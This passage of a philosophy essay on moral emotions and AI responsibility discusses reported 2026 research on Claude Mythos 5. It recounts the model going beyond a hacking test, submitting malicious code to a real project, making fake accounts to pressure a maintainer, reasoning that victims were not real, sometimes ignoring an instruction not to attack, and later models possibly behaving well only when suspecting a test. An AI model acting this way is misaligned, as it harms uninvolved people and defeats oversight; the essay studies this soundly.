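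To test whether a model has something that functions like a moral emotion, such as guilt, researchers would first have to identify a pattern of internal activity associated with that emotion. Finding the pattern wouldn't be enough, because a model needs some representation of guilt just to write a story about a guilty man. Researchers would then have to strengthen or weaken the pattern and observe how the model's behavior changed. If strengthening it only made the word "sorry" more common, the pattern would probably have more to do with vocabulary than with guilt. If it made the model more likely to disclose and correct its own mistakes, even when nobody would have found out, the pattern would be affecting the model's behavior in some of the ways guilt affects people's.

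Such a result would suggest that a model could meet the functional view's requirement. It wouldn't show that the model felt guilty, because the experiment would measure only the pattern's effects. Someone who thinks models feel nothing could accept every measurement, just as someone can accept that Acme's inquiry led it to replace its leaking tanks without thinking Acme was in pain. If a model instead judged and behaved well without a pattern of this kind, that would support the substitution view, which holds that some other capacity can take the place of feeling.

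### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

Snoswell and colleagues think that language models understand morality far better than they act on it. People often make a similar claim about psychopaths, saying that they know right from wrong but don't care.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could hack into computers. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left its internet access on, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure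 the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good grounds for thinking so, it had an excuse, like an actor who fires a prop gun that someone has secretly loaded. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked this by replaying the episode in a simulation. They stopped the model just before it submitted the code and edited the summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

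With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when the researchers let it continue, it still attacked, and it did so in every run even with all 16 additions. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This finding depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

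The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs, which they found concerning. The other 22 runs matter more for Russell's argument, because the instruction usually stopped the model when information about the harm had not. Jack has only external reasons, such as the risk of punishment, to leave the savings account alone. Mythos 5 seems to have had a similarly external grasp of morality, since it could say that the attack would hurt someone but didn't hold back until it was told not to attack.

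The resemblance is limited. Jack holds back because he fears what people will do to him, but nobody threatened the model. The instruction may also have worked partly by making the limits of the task clearer. Levy thinks psychopaths have to predict what other people would say about whether an act is acceptable, but Mythos 5 doesn't have to do this when someone asks it about an attack. It may be using the same knowledge that would have led it to refuse in another setting.

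Several explanations of the gap don't involve emotion. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Training can carry over unevenly in people too. A new teacher may explain well in an interview how to calm an angry pupil, but still shout at one in class.

A question also directs the model's attention. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the attacks included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people, so in many runs the model may never have considered the maintainer until someone asked. Russell could say he would expect this from an agent with no feelings to alert it, but ordinary people also overlook others' interests when they are absorbed in a task. A reminder often works for them, though a reminder in the summary of its work did not work for Mythos 5.

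The researchers mainly suggest that the models engaged in motivated reasoning. They identified 15 bad arguments models gave for thinking the maintainer wasn't real, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All the bad arguments they found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, and so favoured whatever conclusions made finishing seem acceptable. They admit that their evidence for this is fairly indirect, because they lack information about how the models were trained.

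Motivated reasoning is no sign that an agent lacks moral emotions. A salesman may avoid feeling guilty by persuading himself that his customers have read the small print. Motivated reasoning also affects who would blame the model. Talbert blames the psychopath for foreseeing an injury and judging that it is no reason to stop. An agent that convinces itself that there is nobody to injure hasn't made that judgement, though people might still blame it for believing what suited it.

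Lack of feeling also doesn't explain the differences between models well. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with an outsider the model could attack. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Four others did so in between 0.3% and 8% of runs, and two never did. Unless some of these models have moral emotions and others don't, something else must explain most of this variation.

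GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. A low rate isn't always reassuring either. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the reasons it gave for stopping were mostly practical obstacles rather than moral objections.

The gap matters most to those who think agents need emotion to respond to moral considerations, rather than to recognise them. They can point to Mythos 5 as an agent that could recognise a harm without being moved by it. This is weak support, because the gap has other plausible explanations and other models mostly held back. The gap also doesn't support premise (3), which is about understanding. On the substitution view, Mythos 5 lacks a reliable substitute for moral sentiments, at least during long tasks, since a substitute has to make an agent act on moral reasons as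 well as state them. On the degree view, its responsibility might vary with the setting, because it seems to respond to moral reasons better in conversation than during tasks.

Anthropic's later models behaved much better. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. When they held back, their stated reason was usually that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Training may have given them a better substitute for conscience. But they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their behavior was being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. If the later models held back only because they thought someone was watching, they would be more like Jack than Mythos 5 was.
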